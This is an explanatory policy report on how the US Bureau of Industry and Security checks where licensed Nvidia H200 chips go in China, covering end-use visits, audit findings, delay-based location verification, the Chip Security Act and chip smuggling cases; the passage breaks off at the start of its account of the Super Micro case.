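The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 were pre-license checks, about one for every 565 of the 30,500 license applications BIS processed in calendar year 2025. American officials have therefore rarely seen the buyer's premises when BIS grants a license.

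### How a check works

Specialists at BIS choose the cases, and export control officers posted at US embassies and consulates make most of the visits. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), published in May, describes five steps:

1. **Selection.** A specialist searches shipping records, licenses and intelligence reports for risky goods, buyers or destinations, and a supervisor approves the choice.
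2. **Scheduling.** The specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both. The officer arranges a date through the US embassy. The specialist also tries to get the license, export declaration, air waybill and invoice from the exporter.
3. **Visit.** The officer goes to the goods' final destination, checks that the company can account for them and is using them as intended, and collects evidence such as photographs.
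4. **Rating.** The officer writes a trip report and recommends a rating. The specialist enters the results in BIS's case system, and a supervisor makes the final decision.
5. **Follow-up.** If the result is bad, the specialist flags the company and may open an investigation.

A pre-license check works similarly, but it takes place before the chips are shipped, so the officer can only establish whether the company exists, what it does and whether it could plausibly use them.

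The auditors examined checks related to Russia and Belarus from fiscal years 2022 and 2023, and found that which checks were selected depended heavily on who selected them. One specialist looked at shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. The specialists searched millions of records by hand, which a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack." Most of those interviewed did not know about BIS's targeting guidelines or did not use them.

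Licensed AI chips should be much easier to target for checks, because the license already names the buyer. BIS can learn that Alibaba may receive 75,000 H200s without searching millions of records. It still has to decide whether to visit and then gain access to the site.

### Ratings and the Unverified List

BIS gives each check one of three ratings:

| Rating | What the officer found | What BIS staff should do next |
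|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The company is using the goods as the license and the rules allow | Nothing further |
| Unfavorable | Signs of a violation, such as diversion or unauthorized use | Put the company on an internal watch list and open an investigative lead |
| Unverified | The officer could not finish the check, for example because the company refused access or nobody could find it | Put the company on the watch list and consider it for the Unverified List |

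BIS uses its internal watch list to flag companies for closer screening when their names appear in license applications. It also publishes the Unverified List, which names foreign companies whose legitimacy it could not confirm through an end-use check.

The Unverified List restricts exports to listed companies without banning them. An exporter may not use a license exception to supply a listed company. Before sending it goods that are subject to US rules but need no license, the exporter must get a signed statement in which the company agrees to cooperate with end-use checks. These restrictions matter little for an H200, which needs a license for China anyway. For a chip buyer, the main effect of being listed is probably that BIS becomes less willing to approve the next license.

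The Entity List is a stronger penalty because it imposes license requirements on the company. Export Compliance Daily reported that in September 2025, BIS added 32 companies and other organizations to the list, 23 of them in China, for reasons that included evading end-use checks.

BIS doesn't always penalize a company after an unfavorable or unverified check. The May audit covered 676 checks, of which 544 were favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. Staff had not opened an investigative lead for seven of the unfavorable checks. They had not put the company on the watch list for 15 of the unverified ones, and in other cases they took up to 706 days to do so. Only eight of the 94 unverified checks led to a company being added to the Unverified List. Nominating a company for that list is optional, but specialists told the auditors that they should have done so in 19 more cases.

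BIS said that almost 20% of these checks had a result other than favorable, and cited this as evidence that the checks work. The figure does suggest that officers were not simply approving everyone. But BIS chose these cases because they looked risky, so the figure does not mean that 20% of all exports are diverted.

### Visits in mainland China and Hong Kong

US officers have no right to enter a Chinese data center, so in mainland China they depend on the Ministry of Commerce to arrange end-use visits, under terms it agreed on with the US Commerce Department in 2004. Ministry officials can attend the visits. This arrangement makes surprise inspections nearly impossible, and the ministry can block a check by not setting a date.

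In October 2022, BIS announced a policy to discourage such delays. If a foreign government held up a check for 60 days, BIS would start the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. After another 60 days without a check, it would start the process of moving the company to the Entity List. The policy could penalize a company that was willing to be checked, but it gave the company a reason to press its government to schedule the check.

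Visits in Hong Kong can start with a request to the company itself. The May audit describes a company, supposedly based there, that did not answer BIS's request and turned out to have no premises in the territory. The officer recommended the company for the Unverified List, but nobody at BIS nominated it. Supervisors blamed staff turnover.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), published in June, gives the number of post-shipment verifications that BIS approved for the mainland and Hong Kong combined:

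| Fiscal year | Exports | Approved verifications | Exports per verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,300 |

The number nearly quadrupled in fiscal year 2023, which began in the same month as the new policy. The threat of listing may explain some of the increase, but China also dropped most of its pandemic travel restrictions that winter, and these figures can't separate the two effects.

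The last column understates coverage, because most exports are not sensitive. BIS objected to a similar comparison in the May audit, noting that many goods are outside its authority.

The auditors also found that 99 of the 642 verifications in the table were still open months or years later. Officers had never carried out 23 of these, which covered goods worth about $1.75 million. Most of the other 76 had taken place, but specialists had not rated them and sent them to a supervisor, and half had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, staff had failed to put Chinese companies with bad results on the watch list.

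BIS managers learned about the backlog from the auditors. The case system cannot send reminders, so a supervisor has to open each file to see whether it is overdue. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations but disputed the conclusion that it had not done enough to enforce controls on China, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement. That is true, but its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) describes the checks as a critical element of its work. The audit covers a period before the H200 licenses, so BIS may have handled those better.

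### Officers, hiring and budget

BIS had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Earlier that year, a technology policy group cited reports that only two BIS inspection officers covered all of China (Axios' *Tech group pushes back on Trump BIS budget cuts* (2025)).

Congress has since given BIS more money, and the administration has asked for a much larger increase. The enforcement figures below come from Peters (2026), *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, and Kessler (2026), *FY27 BIS Budget*, except for the figure of 12 officers, which comes from Axios.

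| | Fiscal year 2025 | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement funding | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 12 | 25 | 65 |

The 25 may include jobs that BIS has not filled. The request for 40 more matches the number of additional export control officers in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*, so most or all of the increase would go to the people who make these visits. Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026) reports that the administration requested $450 million for BIS as a whole, compared with the $235 million that Congress enacted for 2026.

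Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) reports that a BIS spokesman told The New York Times in November that the bureau had hired more than 90 enforcement officers during 2026. That would be a large addition to an enforcement unit with 299 positions. But many enforcement staff investigate cases inside the United States, so the figure doesn't show how many more people can visit sites abroad, such as warehouses in Shenzhen.

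David Peters, who heads enforcement at BIS, told Congress in February that its resources were "spread thin". In July, Jeffrey Kessler said they were "spread too thin" and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". Officials who are asking for money have a reason to stress shortages, but the 23 missed checks that the auditors found also suggest a shortage. Some of those checks were missed because of poor supervision, which more officers alone would not fix.

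### Could officers check the licensed chips?

By May 2026, BIS had approved nearly 880,000 chips for China, enough to fill about 110,000 eight-chip servers. Officers could not inspect every server, but the chips should be concentrated at a fairly small number of sites, so the number of sites is a better guide to the workload than the number of chips.

Roughly two dozen Chinese firms have permission to buy or handle H200s, according to people who spoke to The New York Times. This is more than the ten approved buyers that Reuters reported, presumably because it includes companies that assemble servers for someone else. Suppose that each of 24 firms has five sites, counting warehouses, assembly plants and data centers (an invented number). Compare the visits they would need with the 174 verifications that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2024:

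| Plan | Visits a year | Share of the 2024 total |
|---|---|---|
| One visit to each firm | 24 | 14% |
| One visit to each site | 120 | 69% |
| A visit to each site every quarter | 480 | 276% |

BIS therefore had enough staff to visit every approved firm once, but not to monitor every site regularly, especially because the same officers also check machine tools, sensors and everything else that needs a license.

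More export control officers would allow more checks. In fiscal year 2025, these officers carried out about 1,620 of the 1,840 checks (88%). If there were 12 officers all year, each averaged 135 checks. At that pace, 25 officers could carry out about 3,400 checks a year, and 65 could carry out about 8,800. Those are worldwide totals, and the Ministry of Commerce could still limit the number of checks in mainland China.

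Officers may also have needed fewer visits to check the licensed chips than the approvals suggest. If most of the shipped H200s really were in Hong Kong warehouses in November, officers could have seen a large share of them in a few trips within one city. The public record does not show whether any officers visited the warehouses.

### What a successful visit proves

In the hypothetical order from earlier, an exporter has shipped 600 H200s for a cloud company in Shenzhen. An officer visits the company and finds 160 chips running and 140 in crates. All the paperwork matches, and BIS rates the check favorable.

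The visit is much stronger evidence than an export declaration. It shows that the approved buyer exists, received chips, and still had 300 of them that day. But another 250 are still in the distributor's warehouse in Hong Kong and 50 are awaiting customs clearance, so the visit accounts for only half of the chips shipped. BIS would need at least one more visit to see the rest.

The rating also goes out of date. If the company sells 40 crated chips to another firm the following week, the rating in BIS's file stays "favorable" until somebody checks again. The company also knows in advance when the officer is coming, so it could move chips in for the visit and out afterward.

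Even an honest visit usually involves a sample. Suppose a data center should have 1,000 servers, and the officer has a list of their serial numbers, picks 30 at random and asks to see them. If 100 servers are missing, the chance that all 30 happen to be there is only about 4%:

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

If 10 servers are missing, which would be 80 chips, the chance that the officer notices nothing is about 74%:

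0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

A short visit is thus likely to find a large gap but will probably miss a small one. The calculation also assumes the officer chooses which servers to check. If the company chooses which racks to show, it can hide a large gap too.

An officer can't tell who is using a server by looking at it. The officer would have to ask for the cloud company's customer records and compare them with the customers named in the license application. Chips that report their own location could help between visits, but they would not identify remote users either.

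Finally, a favorable rating is less reliable when evidence is missing from the file, because a supervisor who approves it is relying mostly on a summary of the check. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed 157 checks for its May audit and found that specialists had left shipping papers or other evidence out of the case system in 111 of them. The specialists later found additional documents for 79 of the 111. For seven checks, they could not find any supporting documents, not even the officer's trip report.

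### Maginfra and New Matrix

In late 2026, reporters did something close to an end-use check by visiting the registered address of New Matrix, a Chinese company founded 17 months earlier. The Trump administration had given the company permission to build H200s into AI servers. *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026), a Turkish edition of their New York Times article, reports that the premises, in an industrial park on the northwestern edge of Beijing, were an empty shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's directory did not list the company, and staff at the park's property office told the Times they had no record of it.

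In September, the Times had reported that Maginfra, another company with permission to handle H200s, had an office that appeared to be unused.

The newspaper also found possible links to companies under US restrictions. Two of New Matrix's main owners appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road, a private equity firm, and its founder, Li Bin. The Commerce Department put Wise Road on the Entity List in 2024. Two analysts told the Times they believed New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with Wise Road. Analysts link Maginfra to Inspur, a server maker also on the Entity List. New Matrix did not respond to the Times, and neither company answered CNBC's requests for comment.

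These links deserve an explanation from BIS, but they don't prove that Wise Road controls New Matrix. Two people can own shares in New Matrix and have roles in Wise Road's companies without Wise Road running New Matrix. If New Matrix is not on the Entity List, Nvidia could truthfully have certified that no listed company was a party to the sale. Checking names against the list would then have missed these links, which a search of Chinese corporate records might have found.

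An empty office does not prove diversion. New Matrix may assemble servers at a factory elsewhere, may have moved since it registered the address, or may have had no work because China was letting in few H200s. To show diversion, investigators would need evidence that somebody sent chips to a place, user or use that the license did not allow, and the reporters' evidence covers only premises and owners.

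If a BIS officer had found the same thing, the obvious rating would have been "unverified," not "unfavorable." BIS should then have put New Matrix on the watch list and considered it for the Unverified List. During a pre-license check, the finding would have been a good reason to hold the license until the company produced a real address.

BIS may never have planned such a visit. The Office of Inspector General describes pre-license checks as a way to establish that end users are valid, and a company that assembles servers for someone else is not the end user. An officer could inspect the buyer's data center thoroughly without visiting the assembler, even though the assembler temporarily holds every chip.

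Brian Mast made the most serious accusation, that the two companies are fake and probably smuggling fronts. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's press release is more cautious, referring to "possible chip-smuggling fronts" in Nvidia's requests. For New Matrix at least, "fake" is too strong if it means the company does not legally exist, because the Times found its owners in Chinese corporate records. The evidence suggests that the companies may be fronts, but the evidence of smuggling is much weaker, since neither an empty office nor a shared owner shows that anyone moved a chip illegally.

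Mast left open whether BIS had approved sales to the two firms, but the Times reported that both had approval.

According to Inquisitr, the committee found that every application listed the diversion risk as "low." That rating can't help officials choose which companies to visit, because it is the same for Tencent, one of the largest companies in China, and for a firm less than two years old with no visible office. The exporters may have judged the risk by the final buyer or used wording they thought BIS expected, so the identical ratings don't show that they lied.

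BIS told the Times that it carefully reviews all applications for national security risks. It also cited its recent hiring and $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025. The hiring may improve future checks, and the penalties show that BIS punishes some violators, but neither shows whether anyone visited New Matrix before approving it. Nvidia spokesperson John Rizzo replied that China's armed forces would have no good reason to rely on American chips, and pointed to Beijing's tight limits on H200 imports. Those limits are a fair reason to doubt that many chips had passed through either company. His argument about the military's motives does not explain who owns New Matrix or where it operates.

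Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, told the Times that neither the Commerce Department nor Nvidia seemed to be doing enough to make sure companies followed the license terms. BIS could answer part of this criticism by saying whether it did a pre-license check on either company and what rating it gave. To find out whether any chips are missing, it would need to ask Nvidia how many H200s it sent to each firm, then ask the firms to show an officer the chips or the receipts from whoever has them now.

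## Can a chip report its own location?

An AI chip that is running and connected to the internet can provide evidence of which country it is in, though usually not which building. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. A fast reply means the chip must be near the server, because no signal can travel faster than light. Officials could repeat this check every day without entering a data center.

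A chip in a crate has no power, so it can't reply to a location check. If about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong warehouses in November, as Reuters' sources said, the check would not have found any of them.

### How a delay check works

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommends timing replies as a way to enforce export controls. A later design document with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven professors and describes the process in detail:

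1. The manufacturer stores a secret digital key in each chip, along with a certificate that identifies it.
2. The chip's owner sets up its network so that the chip can exchange messages with "landmarks", which are servers in known places. Firewalls normally block such messages.
3. A landmark sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with the key. The signature shows which chip replied.
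4. The landmark times several round trips, typically 20, and keeps the shortest. Congestion can only slow a message down, so the shortest time is the most informative.
5. The landmark converts that time into a distance, and other landmarks do the same.
6. The landmarks repeat the measurements over hours or days, and flag the chip only if the odd results persist.

Most AI chips can't contact the landmarks directly, so an ordinary processor in the same server relays the messages. The design must prevent that processor from copying the chip's key.

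### From a delay to a distance

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, or 200 kilometers per millisecond. This gives the formula in the IAPS paper:

greatest distance in km = 200 × one-way delay in milliseconds

The one-way delay is half the round-trip time. IAPS works through an example with real measurements, in which a Japanese company says that its chip is in Tokyo and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The one-way delay is 4.665 milliseconds:

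4.665 × 200 = 933 km

The chip is therefore within 933 kilometers of Osaka. That circle includes most of Japan and South Korea, but the nearest Chinese territory is just outside it. The check rules out China but doesn't show that the chip is in Tokyo, which is about 400 kilometers from Osaka.

Now suppose the company has secretly resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai. The delay rises to 24.24 milliseconds:

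24.24 × 200 = 4,848 km

This circle includes Tokyo as well as most of China, so the result doesn't prove that the chip has moved. But it gives officials a reason to ask why a signal from a chip that is supposed to be in Tokyo takes five times as long as expected to reach Osaka.

The formula gives only a maximum distance because a reply can be slow for many reasons. Messages often take indirect routes and wait in network equipment. IAPS found that the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far away. A delay of 356 milliseconds would put the limit at 35,600 kilometers, which is too large to rule out any place on Earth.

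Radio and satellite links can be faster than fiber, so a cautious official might use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. The limit for the Tokyo chip would then be about 1,400 kilometers, just enough to include Shanghai, so an honest owner could not use the result to prove compliance. IAPS suspects that this stricter formula would often fail to clear compliant chips, perhaps more than half the time. A landmark in Tokyo would help, because shorter distances leave less room for error.

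Location is harder to verify in Hong Kong, which is only about 30 kilometers from Shenzhen. Light in fiber covers that distance in 0.15 milliseconds. Even a one-way delay of 1 millisecond shows only that the chip is within 200 kilometers, a range that includes Hong Kong, Shenzhen and Guangzhou. It would therefore be hard to tell from a delay check whether a licensed H200 had crossed into the mainland.

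### Accuracy in published trials

When several landmarks are used, the chip must be in the area where their circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that researchers can also estimate the chip's most likely position within that area from past measurements of how delay relates to distance.

The later design document cites a 2022 trial in Europe that used 80 landmarks and had a median error of less than 100 kilometers. A 2024 trial in the United States was about as precise with 450 landmarks. IAPS mentions newer methods with a median error below 10 kilometers, given excellent landmark coverage. But half the estimates are off by more than the median. Both trials also took place in regions with dense networks, far from the Chinese border.

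There is less evidence for AI chips themselves. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, report that a rudimentary delay check has worked on Nvidia's H100, which belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H200. They think officials could introduce delay checks in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also considers them highly feasible but estimates that they would take two to four years.

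A determined owner could interfere with the measurements. Slowing the replies enlarges the area where the chip could be, which may itself look suspicious. A faster private connection is a bigger problem because it can make the chip seem closer to a landmark than it is. An attacker might also take over a landmark or extract a chip's key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by physical quirks of their hardware instead of stored keys. Their method recognized up to 100% of chips, but only in small tests.

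IAPS concludes that delay checks would deter companies that fear getting caught, but could not reliably stop a government willing to spend heavily on evasion. The checks could still be worthwhile for export enforcement, since many smugglers are presumably more like those companies.

### Other ways to locate a chip

| Method | What it can show | What officials must trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
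| Network delay | The greatest distance from a landmark | The chip's key and the landmarks | Under $1 million for chip software, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks |
| Satellite positioning | A position within 3 to 100 meters in most conditions | The radio signal and the device reporting it | An antenna and receiver with a clear view of the sky |
| Network address | The probable location of the internet connection | Internet records, and the owner not to relay its traffic | Almost nothing |
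| Software inventory report | The chips and sites that the owner has enrolled | The owner | Nvidia's software is free |
| Physical inspection | The chips in one building on one day | The inspector, the serial numbers and the host's records | Staff time and travel |

Satellite positioning is by far the most precise of the remote methods, but researchers have cheaply faked civilian satellite signals, and real signals may not reach a server deep inside a data center. The later design document suggests using authenticated satellite signals near borders, where delay checks are weakest, though owners would have to install antennas.

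The cost figures for delay checks come from Avellar and Grunewald. In 2024, IAPS gave a much lower estimate of under $1 million to set up a system and run it for several years. Even at $12.5 million a year, the landmarks would cost about $14 a year for each of the 879,868 chips that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved for China by May, and the same landmarks could check chips in other countries.

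Physical inspection is the only method in the table that can find a chip with no power, but inspectors can be deceived. In a 2026 indictment, prosecutors alleged that men linked to the server maker Super Micro had used dummy servers with serial-number stickers to stand in for servers already smuggled to China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check whether the equipment works.

Another, cheaper proposal is a physical check. BIS would choose chips at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. This would also work for chips still in crates. Data centers already replace some chips as they fail, and one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips found that about 0.45% needed replacing each year. But BIS would first need a registry of who has each chip, listed by serial number.

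### Nvidia's monitoring software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced software that lets data center operators monitor their chips' power use, temperature and errors. Customers can choose whether to install it. *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*, a copy of a Reuters report from that month, adds that the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. The company told Wccftech that the software could indicate the country in which a chip was operating.

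Nvidia has since released the product, called Fleet Intelligence, free to all its data center customers. The software that customers install reads data from the chips but can't change their settings, and customers can inspect its source code. According to Nvidia's launch post, customers can view their chips by "compute zones", which are groups of machines they have enrolled at the same site. The post doesn't mention location estimates based on network delay, so it isn't clear whether the released version includes them.

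Fleet Intelligence is of little use for checking the licensed H200s. It can monitor Hopper chips such as the H200, but it cryptographically verifies a chip's identity only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. A company that planned to resell its chips illegally could also leave the software off. Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the technology could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

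### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking mandatory. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced it in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsors the Senate version. The original text (Rep. Bill Huizenga's office, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every chip the bill covers.

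The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a weaker version in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The new text, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, "to the maximum extent practicable".

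That mechanism does not have to involve the chip reporting anything. An earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), listed periodic on-site audits, certifications by an American company that controls the chips, delay checks, and other methods the Commerce Department might choose. Rehman writes that the March version also leaves the choice to the department. If the bill became law, the department could comply by requiring audits alone.

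Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which would give companies time to move chips, instead of surprise ones. The criticism is fair, but surprise audits would be nearly impossible in mainland China anyway.

The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026. In mid-November, lawmakers were negotiating whether to include it in the annual defense bill, which almost always passes. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signaled support for a group of bills to tighten restrictions on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The group probably includes the Chip Security Act, which was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the defense bill in November.

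### The dispute over mandatory checks

Supporters of location verification argue that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips go after export, a point Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress makes in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang strengthened their case on December 3, when he told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Delay checks are also much easier to scale up than visits by export control officers.

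The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do it, but they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account. Foster sponsors the bill, so he has reason to stress such remarks. But the H100 prototype and Nvidia's own software make "infeasible" hard to defend for Nvidia's chips. "Untested" is fairer, since nobody has published a trial on a large fleet of AI chips whose owners were trying to cheat.

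Nvidia says it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." in its chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill forbids them, but the passage it quotes states only that the bill does not *require* mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch.

A delay check needs only a signed reply, so it can work without any way to turn the chip off. But customers have some reason to worry that one might be added later. IAPS suggests that chips could eventually shut down or slow down if nobody can verify their location, and the later design document makes a similar suggestion. Any new function that answers messages from outside also gives hackers something else to attack.

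**Privacy.** A data center operator may not want a foreign government or a supplier to know where its chips are. Delay checks offer some privacy because they place a chip only within a circle hundreds of kilometers wide, which doesn't identify a building. To offer more, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that a chip measure its own distance from a landmark and report only that it is in a permitted area. Officials would then have to trust the chip's calculation, so the chip would need better protection against tampering.

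Mandatory location checks could drive foreign buyers to suppliers whose chips don't have them. IAPS argues that the checks could also help sales, because the United States would have less need for restrictions on whole countries if it could tell which chips had moved. That benefit depends on Washington relaxing its rules, which the bill's supporters cannot promise to foreign customers.

Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20. An American law requiring location checks would give them a stronger reason to keep licensed chips out. Making the monitoring software open source would only partly address their suspicions, because its code wouldn't reveal hidden controls in the chip itself. The Commerce Department could choose on-site audits for these chips instead, but those would also need Beijing's cooperation. Supporters of location checks who want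 fewer chips to reach China may not see a Chinese refusal as a drawback.

### Why a location doesn't identify the user

Avellar and Grunewald treat a chip's location, end user and end use as separate things to verify. The key in a chip identifies the hardware, but officials would need a registry of every sale to find the owner. Companies are least likely to report illegal sales.

Remote customers are even harder to detect by checking a chip's location. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Scott cites reports that Chinese developers use advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A delay check on a chip in Singapore would correctly place it near Singapore, whoever was using it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest also auditing how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer.

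Suppose that the 1,000 H200s in the earlier example could all answer delay checks. At most 160 would reply, because the rest are in crates or warehouses or don't exist yet. If the cloud company then sells 40 of its crated chips to another Shenzhen firm, which turns them on, up to 200 chips would reply from the Shenzhen area. An official who knew only the locations might conclude that the approved buyer had installed 40 more chips, when it had sold them illegally.

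## How have controlled chips reached buyers without a license?

Chinese companies have gained access to restricted American chips by buying smuggled ones, buying through foreign subsidiaries, and renting computing power in other countries. The count of licensed exports to China includes none of these chips, so a low count is weak evidence that Chinese companies lack computing power.

| Route | Where the chips are | What US export records show, at most | Does it need a US license? |
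|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | China | A sale to another country, or a false description | Yes |
| Purchase by a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary | The subsidiary's country | An export to that country | Yes, since November 2023 |
| Remote access (renting chips over a network) | The data center's country | An export to that country | Yes, since November 2026, above a size threshold |

Suppose a Chinese AI developer has 1,000 licensed H200s in Shenzhen and 2,000 at its Malaysian subsidiary, and rents another 3,000 in Japan. It can use 6,000 chips, but the export records for China would show only 1,000, even if everyone filed honestly. If it also bought 500 smuggled chips, the records might still list those as being in Thailand.

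Smugglers have to lie about where the chips are going or who will use them, but a subsidiary or a cloud company may not need to, because its chips really are in Malaysia or Japan.

### Subsidiaries and rented chips

A Chinese company's subsidiary can lawfully buy restricted chips abroad if the seller has a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that the license requirement depends on where the ultimate parent company is headquartered, wherever the subsidiary is. BIS introduced this requirement in November 2023 and restated it on May 31, 2026, because exporters had become unsure whether it still applied.

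In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide chip licensing plan from the last days of the Biden administration. CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) explains that this left companies unsure whether the older subsidiary requirement still applied. Some may have sold chips to Chinese subsidiaries during that year believing they needed no license.

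A chip sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary inside the United States is domestic, so it is not an export. In November 2026, a group of senators urged the Commerce Department to deal with such subsidiaries, along with smuggling and remote access, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

The legal status of past remote access is disputed. Nvidia has said that US rules allow renting out chips abroad. The November 2026 rule restricts the practice from now on, but Morrison Foerster notes that BIS also used the rule to make "contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier arrangements. Not every chip that a Chinese company has rented should therefore be counted as smuggled.

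### Singapore's fraud cases

Singapore has charged five people and six companies over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Home affairs minister K. Shanmugam said in March 2025 that American suppliers had provided the servers to companies in Singapore, and that the servers then went to Malaysia (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of media conference with Mr K Shanmugam, Minister for Home Affairs*). Investigators did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination.

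Most of the charges concern a group of companies called Aperia. Between November 2023 and February 2025, three of its executives allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers (Chua, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). Another defendant, Li Ming, allegedly told Super Micro that a company outside the group would hold the servers and lease them to customers.

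The best figure for the number of servers comes from the charges against Shi Bingzhe, the fifth person charged. Two companies linked to him allegedly bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. Aperia may have sold others elsewhere, so the total for the case may be higher. Police have barred the sale of a bungalow worth about 55 million Singapore dollars. Aperia's chief executive, Alan Wei Zhaolun, allegedly used more than 38 million Singapore dollars of criminal proceeds to buy a house, according to *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026).

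These are all charges, not convictions, and they allege fraud and related offenses under Singaporean law rather than violations of US export controls. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) states that Singapore does not enforce export controls that other countries impose unilaterally. To prove the fraud, prosecutors must show that the defendants lied to the suppliers but need not show that any chip reached China, so even guilty verdicts could leave the servers' final destination unknown.

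An anonymous tip exposed the scheme. Shanmugam said the tip did not come from any government, which suggests that neither American shipping records nor an end-use check prompted the investigation.

Sales figures would not have helped much either, because billing addresses greatly overstated how many chips went to Singapore. In February 2025, Singapore's second trade minister, Tan See Leng, said that Nvidia products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of the company's revenue. The rest of what Nvidia billed to businesses in Singapore involved no shipments into the country.

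### Hao Global's guilty plea

The smuggling case best established in court is in Texas. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025, to smuggling and unlawful export activities, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Because that figure includes failed attempts, the value of the chips actually exported could be lower.

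Court papers describe one of the orders in detail. On January 15, 2025, a company called Fortune Global wired $1.5 million to Hao Global, The Wire China reports. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards, the circuit boards that hold the chips in a server. Together, the boards would hold 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. Hsu and Lenovo agreed to split the order into three transactions, starting with 32 boards.

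This gives a real price, which is rare in smuggling cases:

$55.6 million ÷ 2,400 chips ≈ $23,200 per chip

At that price, $160 million would buy about 6,900 chips.

Lenovo's customer was apparently a company in Texas, so Lenovo's sales records could have shown an ordinary domestic order. The bank transfers are better evidence of who was really paying. Export declarations record the value of the goods but not the source of the money.

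### The Super Micro case

The largest American case involves servers made by Super Micro, a California company. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, the company's co-founder; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker.

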